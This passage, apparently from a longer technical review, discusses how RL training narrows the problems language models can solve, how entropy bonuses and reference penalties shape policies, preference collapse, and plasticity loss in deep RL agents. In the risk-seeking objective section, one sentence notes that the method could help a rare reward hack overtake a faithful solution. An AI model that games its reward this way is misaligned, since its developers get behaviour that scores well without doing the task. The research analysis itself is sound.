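Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any of 100 problems on each attempt. After RL, it solves 50 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 50. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 5% to 40%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model would solve nearly all 100, since its chance of solving each one at least once is 1 − 0.95^128, or about 99.9%, while the trained model would still solve only 50.

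Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, than its trained version did. In one run they followed from start to finish, the share of training questions solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. More problems reached an accuracy near 100%, but more also fell to zero.

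Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

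Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model.

They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not give it fundamentally new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. But it also found that longer RL can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

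*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer and on a wider range of tasks, while periodically replacing the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are gains in average score, so they do not show whether the trained model could solve problems that the starting model failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let the trained model overtake the base model.

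RL does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Zhao and colleagues found that RL on easy GSM8K questions improved pass@64 on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, although pass@1 barely changed. In Jin and colleagues' seventeen runs, even the lowest-entropy group solved slightly more problems in 64 tries than the base model did.

The experiments with the key and the hammer suggest why the results vary. In those experiments, RL taught models a behaviour that the base model almost never showed, as long as training contained enough successful examples. A solution that the base model finds once in 256 attempts will appear in only about 3% of groups of eight attempts. RL may never reinforce it, and updates on other problems can make it even rarer.

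Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, avoids this limit. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 solved far more problems than the original model at every number of attempts they tested. DeepSeek-R1 supplied solutions that the smaller model would rarely or never have sampled itself.

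## What entropy bonuses and reference penalties can preserve

Training on reward alone gives no weight to alternatives that earn less, and the softmax update can suppress one that earns just as much. To counter this, developers often add a second term to the objective. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability more evenly across its options, and a reference penalty penalises it for moving away from an earlier model, usually the base model. Both terms change the policy that training moves towards, and that policy has an exact formula.

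### The policy that training moves towards

Suppose a policy gives action i the probability pᵢ, the action earns the reward rᵢ, and training maximises the average reward plus τ × H, where H is the entropy and τ is the strength of the bonus, or temperature. Moving a tiny amount of probability from action j to action i changes the average reward in proportion to rᵢ − rⱼ and the entropy in proportion to ln pⱼ − ln pᵢ. At the optimum no such move helps, so the two effects must cancel:

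rᵢ − rⱼ = τ × ln(pᵢ/pⱼ)

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ). If the kitchen and the workshop yield 6 grams each, the hall yields 2 and the temperature is 2, the robot ends up choosing them 47%, 47% and 6% of the time. Its starting probabilities don't appear in the formula, so an early lead for the kitchen doesn't affect the final probabilities.

A reference penalty subtracts β × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the reference model's probability for action i and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same. The same argument makes pᵢ proportional to qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β), so

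pᵢ/pⱼ = (qᵢ/qⱼ) × exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)

Two equally rewarded actions keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. With a strength of 2, the robot that started at 50% kitchen, 30% workshop and 20% hall ends at 60%, 36% and 3%. It still chooses the kitchen 1.67 times as often as the workshop, whereas the ordinary softmax update would have driven the workshop's share to zero.

With a reference penalty, a difference in reward multiplies the better action's odds by a fixed factor, so the worse action keeps some probability. Suppose an incumbent behaviour has a reference probability of 90%, and a challenger has 10% but earns 0.2 more reward. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the challenger's odds rise from 1/9 to (1/9) × e², or 0.82, which is a share of 45%. The table gives the challenger's final share for other reward gaps and penalty strengths.

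| Challenger's lead in reward | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 45% | 12% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 23% |

At 45%, preserving the incumbent lowers the policy's average reward by 0.11, because the policy still takes the worse action 55% of the time.

Training may also approach this optimum slowly. The penalty in effect adds β × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) to an action's reward, so a behaviour that has become rarer than in the reference model gets a bonus that grows as it becomes rarer. If bad luck cuts the challenger from 10% to 0.1%, its effective lead over the incumbent grows from 0.2 to 0.67. But the softmax update still multiplies the advantage by the action's probability, so the challenger's logit rises about 27 times more slowly than it did at 10%.

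Replacing the reference model during training, as *Scaling Up RL* describes, removes the limit on how far a better behaviour can spread. Each replacement makes the current odds the new starting point, and the reward gap multiplies them again. The challenger would go from 45% to 86% after one replacement and 98% after two. The penalty would still preserve behaviours that earn equal reward, but any lead one of them had gained by luck would become part of the new reference.

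With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula applies to whole answers, not directly to strategies. Suppose the reference model is adding the numbers from 1 to 100. It pairs them off in 60% of its answers and writes a program in the other 40%. Pairing is right 90% of the time, and the program is right 60% of the time. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The optimum then contains almost only right answers, and pairing's share is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%. This figure assumes that training can remove wrong answers one by one. If the model can't predict which answers will fail, each strategy acts like a single action whose reward is its success rate. The gap of 0.3 between the success rates then multiplies the odds of pairing by e³, which raises its share to 97%. Real training probably falls between these two cases.

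### Choosing the strength

How much a weaker strategy is suppressed depends only on the reward gap divided by the strength of the bonus or penalty, and developers don't know the gaps in advance. A strength that preserves two nearly equal strategies will do little for one that trails by more, and a strength large enough to protect that strategy will prevent the model from learning small improvements.

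Entropy bonuses have a further problem in language models, because there are so many possible outputs. OPT-1.3B, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, the right token earns 1 and every other token earns 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the right token is 22,000 times as likely as any one wrong token, but there are enough wrong tokens that the model answers correctly only 30% of the time. Longer answers make this worse, since the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with length.

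In practice, the bonus usually applies to the average entropy of the next-token choices, so this formula is only a rough guide. But training runs show a similar failure called entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become increasingly random. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that measures against entropy collapse can cause it. According to *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained normally with a coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005 its entropy exploded by step 40. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 0.01 on the same model in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, and its entropy began to grow out of control only after about 400 steps. The safe range evidently depends on the rest of the training recipe.

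The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the questions. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different entropy coefficients. Larger coefficients improved accuracy on competition problems and reduced it on grade-school problems. But at 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer.

Higher entropy doesn't guarantee that a model keeps more solutions, either. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 59.8% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. With the entropy bonus, the model solved only 50.1%, although its average accuracy on a single attempt was higher.

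### Preference collapse

When the reward comes from human preferences, the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how people are divided between them. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model so that the share who prefer answer A to answer B equals exp(r_A)/[exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]. If 80% prefer A, the gap r_A − r_B is ln 4, or about 1.39. A policy that only maximises reward would always give A, even if only 51% of people preferred it.

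Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it preference collapse when training virtually ignores minority preferences. They argue that on questions of opinion, a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. An entropy bonus with a temperature of exactly 1 achieves this in theory. A reference penalty achieves it only if its strength is 1 and the reference model has no preference of its own.

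Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time, but 80% of people prefer B. With a penalty of strength 1, the trained model gives B only 31% of the time, because the formula multiplies people's 4-to-1 odds in favour of B by the reference model's 9-to-1 odds against it. If the reference model never gives B, the trained model won't either, however strongly people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B often came close to this before RL. Given two of its own answers, the reference model often put nearly all the probability on one of them, while the reward model was more evenly split. They suspect this is partly because longer answers tend to have much lower probabilities.

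Weakening the penalty reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers usually choose strengths between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. At 0.1, a preference of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. In the example above, B would go from 31% to over 99.99%.

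Their remedy gives the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model separate strengths, τ and β. The optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to qᵢ^(β/τ) × exp(rᵢ/τ). With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the model in the example gives B 76% of the time, which is close to the 80% share of people who prefer B.

Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. With 128 attempts at each problem, their version did 10% better than the standard method on the hardest grade-school problems, but worse on easy and medium ones. Quality also fell when the entropy bonus was too strong. They point out that some disagreement between raters is random error, so preserving every preference in the data would also preserve mistakes that favouring the majority removes.

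When Xiao and colleagues tried the pure entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. They then applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and the standard penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured by KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

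### Newer ways to control entropy

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 adjust the strength during training or change the update itself. Mesh Learning acts on methods of solution, but these act on tokens, questions or rewards, so they don't directly protect a strategy that is disappearing. The table compares them with ordinary GRPO and, where the researchers tested one, a fixed entropy bonus. The rows aren't comparable with each other because they differ in models, measures or mathematics benchmarks.

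| Method | Model | Measure | GRPO | Fixed bonus | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bonus (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | Average accuracy | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Entropy-flow control (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | 45.5% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| Probability-dependent clipping (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | 51.4% | 50.4% | 56.1% |
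| Semantic-entropy curriculum (Cao and colleagues) | 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Solved at least once in 8 to 32 attempts | 61.6% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Risk-seeking objective (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 45.3% | – | 48.3% |

Zhang and colleagues adjust the entropy bonus during training, with a target of 40% of the model's initial entropy. After each step, they raise the bonus if entropy is below the target and lower it if entropy is above. They apply the bonus only to questions that the model gets right less than a fifth of the time. The adjustment addresses the unknown strength of the bonus, and the restriction addresses the difference between easy and hard questions. The method clearly beat GRPO, but it was only 0.4 points ahead of Cui and colleagues' technique, which restrains the tokens with the highest covariance.

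Entropy-flow control, from Xu and colleagues, rescales token updates instead of adding an entropy bonus. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, then λ = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero.

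Much of the gain in the table comes from making fewer updates per batch. Ordinary GRPO made eight, and GRPO with a single update reached 50.1%, so balancing the flows added only 2.3 points. It is also unclear how the balancing helped. λ averaged only about 0.001 over training, which changes an update by 0.1%. Holding λ at that value gave 49.8%, no better than leaving it out, so any benefit must come from varying λ from batch to batch. Part of the gain could also be chance, and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the test benchmarks, which inflates every score.

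*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the clipping limits on each update according to the token's probability. In the first half of training, rare tokens in right answers can gain more probability and common ones less, which raises entropy. In the second half, rare tokens in wrong answers can lose more probability, which lowers entropy again. Reward was lower than under GRPO early in training and higher later. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 33.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 15.9% to 17.0% for the general model Qwen2.5-7B.

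*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a curriculum that orders questions from low to high semantic entropy. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, and the researchers group the answers by final result. If all eight agree, the entropy over the groups is zero. This method treats agreement as a sign that a question is easy, although a model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer.

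The method also applies a reference penalty, but only to tokens whose entropy is already low. The penalty is four times as strong on those that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 30% to 50%, a gain of six problems, while average accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.8% to 73.8%. The method also needs extensive preparation, with about 136,000 answers for a training set of 17,000 questions.

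**Risk-seeking objective.** Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with (1/κ) × ln(average of e^(κr)). When κ is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as κ grows it approaches the best reward the policy ever gets. The advantage of an answer with reward r becomes

(1/κ) × [e^(κr)/(average of e^(κr)) − 1]

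When κ = 2 and only one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 under the ordinary average. If 15 are right, each gets only 0.03. Training therefore puts more weight on questions the model rarely solves.

In a test with 100 options, the policy started concentrated around an option with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. It stayed there with ordinary updates and with κ below 4, but found the best option with κ of 4 or more. The same change would presumably help a rare reward hack overtake a faithful solution, since the formula depends only on the reward.

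On language models, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by about four points on average, and single-attempt accuracy rose by about two points on three of the models. Across five benchmarks, 8% of questions went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way. Some reliability was lost, as 3% of questions went from always solved to usually solved and 1% went the other way. Two of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still solved fewer problems than their base models when given hundreds of attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting point. If every answer in a group is wrong, the new advantages are all zero, as in GRPO, so the method can amplify a rare success only after the model has produced one.

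## Primacy bias and loss of plasticity in deep RL agents

In most of the experiments so far, a better behaviour lost out because the agent rarely tried it. But an agent can also try the better behaviour, record its reward and train on that record without learning the behaviour, because earlier training has left its network less able to learn. An old behaviour can therefore stay dominant even when the agent's own data contain a better one.

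Primacy bias is the tendency of a deep RL agent to overfit early experience and underuse later evidence. It overlaps with loss of plasticity, which is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an old skill.

### Overtraining on early experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the bias with a deliberately extreme experiment. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep RL method that learns from a replay memory. SAC normally updates its networks once for every step the robot takes. In a second version, the agent collected 100 steps, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then went back to normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

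Ordinary replay has a milder form of the same imbalance. SAC stores every step and samples uniformly from those stored so far, so early steps have more chances to be drawn. With one update per step, the step recorded at time i is drawn on average 1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/T times by time T for each place in the training batch, which is about ln(T/i). After a million steps, this is about 9 times for the 100th step, 6.9 for the 1,000th and 0.7 for the 500,000th. In the overtrained agent, each of the first 100 steps was drawn on average 1,000 times per place before normal training started.

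Nikishin and colleagues then tested whether bad data could explain such failures. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its stored experience to a newly initialised agent of the same design, the new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected enough information to run well but couldn't turn it into a good policy. The new agent also had the advantage of starting with a large and varied set of experience, so it never had to train on only a handful of steps.

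In another task, an agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart and received a reward only when it succeeded. Some runs made no progress. Researchers searched the memory of one such agent and found that it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, so they concluded that the problem was optimisation rather than exploration. In the experiments with the key and the hammer, by contrast, the models could learn to switch but almost never tried it.

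Poor learning can still lead to poor exploration. An overfitted agent performs poorly, so it collects worse data, which makes recovery harder.

### Resetting part of the network

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues replaced the network's last few layers with new random weights at regular intervals during training, while keeping the agent's stored experience. They tested this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows little experience, and on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each score in the table is an average over the middle half of the results, and is the best over several training settings.

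| Agent | Benchmark | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Control Suite, from body measurements | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Control Suite, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Resets raised the scores by 26% to 34%. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the memory still held the agent's past experience. Emptying the memory as well seriously harmed performance. Resets brought no major benefit on a task that SAC already learned reliably. Standard protections against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, did not overcome the bias as resets did.

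The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per step, as one would expect if overtraining on early data is part of the problem. Resets improved SPR's performance by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubled SAC's at 32. Without resets, more updates extract more from each step but also increase the influence of the earliest data.

### Learning task after task

A network can also lose plasticity without such heavy overtraining. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define the loss by comparison with a new network:

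plasticity loss = error of the old network after training on a new task − error of a new network after the same training

If the old network ends with a 30% error rate and the new one with 12%, the loss of plasticity is 18 percentage points. A negative figure means the earlier training helped.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how well neural networks keep learning over thousands of tasks. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of two-way choices, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The average difficulty stayed the same, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th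 task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

A second experiment added object categories five at a time until there were 100. At first, the network that had learned the earlier categories did better than one retrained from scratch on the same images. After 40 categories it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with the policy gradient method PPO. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, PPO learned well until the first change and did worse after each one. With constant friction, performance also collapsed, after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Even in a fixed task, an agent's data changes as it learns, because a better policy takes it into new situations.

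Their remedy, continual backpropagation, renews a few little-used units throughout training. (A unit is one of the simple calculators that make up a layer of a network.) The method works as follows:

1. For each unit, it keeps a running average of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A low figure means that later layers hardly depend on the unit.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest figure and gives it new random incoming weights.
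3. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the renewed unit does not disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise look useless at once.

In the experiment with 100 categories, the method replaced one of the last layer's 512 units roughly every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the walking task, the method and a small penalty on large weights together let the ant keep improving for all 50 million steps.

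Resets and unit renewal both restore something the network lost during training. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what it is.

### Dormant units

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input is negative in every situation the agent meets, its output is always zero and so is the gradient for its incoming weights, so the unit can't easily recover.

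Klein and colleagues describe a common measure in which a unit's score is its average absolute output divided by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score falls below a chosen threshold. In a layer of four units with average absolute outputs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the scores are also 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the last unit is dormant. In the walking experiment, most of the PPO network's units became dormant.

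But the number of dormant units is an unreliable sign of lost plasticity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that the dormant share rose during PPO training in every setting with units of this kind. The share stayed flat in networks trained by evolution, which uses random mutation and selection instead of gradients. An untrained network of the same shape, which hasn't lost any plasticity, had as many dormant units as the evolved ones. A rise in the dormant share is therefore more informative than the share itself.

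A rise in dormant units is neither necessary nor sufficient for plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tracked dormant units in small language models. The model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity than the larger models they examined, and it kept losing plasticity after its share of dormant units had stopped rising.

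### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during long training, and large weights can slow learning. Many networks rescale the outputs of each layer to a standard size, so only the direction of a unit's weights matters. An update of size 0.1 at right angles to the weights turns them by about 5.7 degrees if their length is 1, but by only about 0.57 degrees if their length is 10. Klein and colleagues list other possible effects, including units that get stuck at one extreme and an error surface that curves so sharply that gradient steps become unreliable.

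In the walking experiment, weights grew steadily under PPO. A penalty on large weights stopped the growth and reduced the damage, but it also made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. In the language models, average weight size did not track loss of plasticity well. One model kept improving at new material while its weights grew, and another got worse while its weights shrank.

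### Shrinking feature rank

A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to choose an action. Feature rank is the number of independent directions in which the features vary across situations. If the cleaning robot's network produces almost the same features on Monday and Friday, adjusting the final layer cannot make it sweep the kitchen on one day and the workshop on the other.

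Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, measured this in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots. The rank of the policy network fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (each robot had two versions of the network). Performance collapsed in three games and for three robots. Extra passes over each batch of data made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer passes if training continued long enough.

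To check whether the network could still learn, they trained saved copies of it to imitate a randomly initialised network, a task unrelated to the game, using a fixed number of updates. The error left after these updates rose over the course of the agent's training and increased sharply around the time the rank collapsed, so the agent could no longer fit new targets even when the researchers supplied them.

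The collapsed agents had high policy entropy. Almost every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on terms that were the same in every situation. A robot in this state would choose among its rooms almost at random, whatever the day of the week. Loss of plasticity can therefore preserve an old behaviour, as in the overtrained agents, or destroy the agent's behaviour altogether. In the second case, a developer who monitored only entropy would see varied behaviour and could miss the collapse.

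### How PPO's safeguard fails

PPO's clipping limits the policy change in each situation separately. When the features of different situations become nearly proportional, an update for one situation also changes the policy in the others, so clipping can fail to prevent sudden damage.

Moalla and colleagues analysed a toy case, to which we can add numbers. Suppose the robot's network has one working unit left, which outputs 1 on Mondays and 2 on Fridays. Each room's logit is that output times the room's weight. The kitchen and the workshop have equal weights, so the robot chooses each half the time. The kitchen has a positive advantage on both days, and the clipping limit is 1.2.

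Updates from Monday's data raise the probability of choosing the kitchen on Monday to 60%, where clipping stops them. This requires a logit difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The unit's output is twice as large on Friday, so the difference is 0.81 and the probability of choosing the kitchen is 69%, or 1.38 times its old value. Clipping stops Friday's samples from raising this probability further, but it doesn't stop Monday's samples from doing so. If the unit's output on Friday were −2 instead of 2, the same updates would cut Friday's probability to 31%, even though the kitchen was the better choice.

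In the real agents, probabilities moved far outside the clipping limits around the time of the collapse. Before that, when the features were still rich, there was no clear relationship between feature quality and how far the probabilities moved outside the limits. Moalla and colleagues therefore restrict their causal claim mostly to the period of collapse.

They also added a penalty on changes to the inputs of the last hidden layer's units between one version of the policy and the next. This reduced the number of dead units, raised the rank and kept probabilities closer to the limits. Agents no longer collapsed in two games where they had before. The agents were small and lacked the normalisation layers that most modern networks have, so the result may not carry over to language models.

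### Early overfitting or a damaged network?

Klein and colleagues report that recent work has "moved away from the hypothesis of early overfitting" towards measurable causes, such as dead units, weight growth and loss of rank. They think that many updates per step amplify the loss of plasticity, since agents with standard settings lose plasticity on some Atari games too. The ant also fits this view, because its performance improved for millions of steps before collapsing.

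Some of the work they survey reinterprets the original overtraining experiment. SAC estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its updates rely on its own estimates for actions it has never tried. If one of these estimates is too high, the error produces a large update, which makes the weights grow and can raise the estimate further. Training repeatedly on a small fixed set of steps makes this worse, because the agent gets no new experience to correct the estimate. One method limits this growth by keeping the features at a fixed length, and agents using it matched ordinary agents even after overtraining on a few early steps. The early data may therefore have harmed the original agents by making their estimates grow too large, and an agent may be able to overtrain on early data without losing the ability to learn later.

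This undermines the strongest reading of primacy bias, in which whatever an agent learns first has a lasting influence on it. The first experience matters in the overtraining experiment largely because the agent trained on it so many times before seeing anything else.

The newer explanations are also incomplete. Resets revive dormant units, shrink the weights and change the curvature of the error surface all at once, so their success doesn't show which change mattered. Klein and colleagues describe one attempt to isolate a cause, in which an optimiser designed to find flatter regions reduced the curvature far more than resets did. Agents trained with resets still earned more reward, so curvature can't be the whole explanation. Most of the other links to plasticity loss are correlations, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) similarly criticises methods that reset units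 without explaining why plasticity disappears.

How well a remedy works also depends on the task. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs, stabilises SAC on a simulated dog that it otherwise fails to control, but harms performance on another set of robot tasks. The speed at which tasks change may matter too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that the abrupt task switches in most experiments are unrealistic, and reports that gradual changes reduce the loss of plasticity.

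### Language models

There is good evidence that language models can lose plasticity during long pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight models, with 5 to 314 million weights, on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, but the decline began later in larger models. The number of training blocks before the decline grew with the number of weights raised to the power 0.83, so a model twice the size can train about 1.8 times as long before declining. Extrapolating, they predict a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Three smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed from the start. The effects were small, typically around a percent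 or less of the learning measure.

There is little evidence that RL itself reduces a language model's plasticity. Several studies show that a model's earlier training limits what RL achieves, but they don't establish that the network has become worse at learning.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*When RL Fails after SFT*, 2026) come closest. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on worked mathematics answers, for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

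| Starting model | Token entropy before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 passes, then repaired | – | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The overtrained model started slightly ahead but finished behind. During RL its gradients were larger but its weights moved less, which suggests that the network resisted change. But its entropy was also almost zero, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 equally likely options per token, against 1.20 for the other model. Its groups of eight answers probably contained less variety for GRPO to learn from, so a failure to sample alternatives could explain part of the gap.

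The repair averaged the overtrained weights with those of the base model, then restored the base model's values for a small share of units that contributed most to overconfident predictions. This both undid much of the weight change and restored entropy, so it can't separate the two explanations either. In a similar comparison on an 8-billion-weight model, the overtrained version finished only 1.3 points behind.

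In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the overtraining experiment on a language model. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data, and its mathematics scores never caught up with those of a normally trained copy. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the model did not generate its own data as it would in GRPO. No developer would train 200 times on one small batch, and the result shows only that early overtraining can do lasting harm.

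Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, treat pretraining as the early experience that later biases RL. In a controlled test, they pretrained a small network to recognise images, with some categories much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. The share of images it could label correctly within several attempts fell. A network that started RL from random weights did not show this decline. RL took longer to master the rare categories when the pretraining was more lopsided.

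This test has the same ambiguity. A network with random weights and ten categories to choose from names each about a tenth of the time, so it soon earns rewards for all of them. A pretrained network may hardly ever name a rare category, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to reinforce. The pretrained network still reached perfect training accuracy on the rare categories with enough steps, so it had not lost the ability to learn them.

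Nguyen and colleagues found that they could often predict the effect of RL on language models well with a linear approximation, which assumes that each weight's influence on the output stays what it was before RL. The models' internal features also hardly changed, which suggests that RL mostly reuses what pretraining built. But any smooth function looks linear if its inputs change only slightly, and RL on language models uses very small updates, so the result leaves open whether the features could have changed more.

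Other studies favour different explanations:

- *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that later updates mostly amplify directions that training set early on. It attributes this to a sparse and noisy reward signal.
- *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) discusses plasticity loss but blames the shrinking range of solvable problems on interference, in which learning some problems damages others, and on repeated reinforcement of the problems the model solved first.
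- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both its single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems it solved in 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL only sharpened what the model could already do.

The last result implies that the training just before RL matters a lot. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning narrowed the range of answers the model sampled or reduced its ability to learn new ones.

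### Never sampled or no longer learnable

One can separate these failures by taking sampling out of the experiment. The first step is to search the agent's recent data for rewarded examples of the alternative. If there are hardly any, the agent's failure to learn it is weak evidence about plasticity. The second step is to train both the old network and a comparison network on the same fixed set of successful examples, from any source, for the same number of updates. Neither network chooses its own data, so a difference between them must come from how well they learn.

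| Old network | Comparison network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Learns | The agent rarely sampled the alternative |
| Fails or learns much more slowly | Learns | The old network has lost plasticity |
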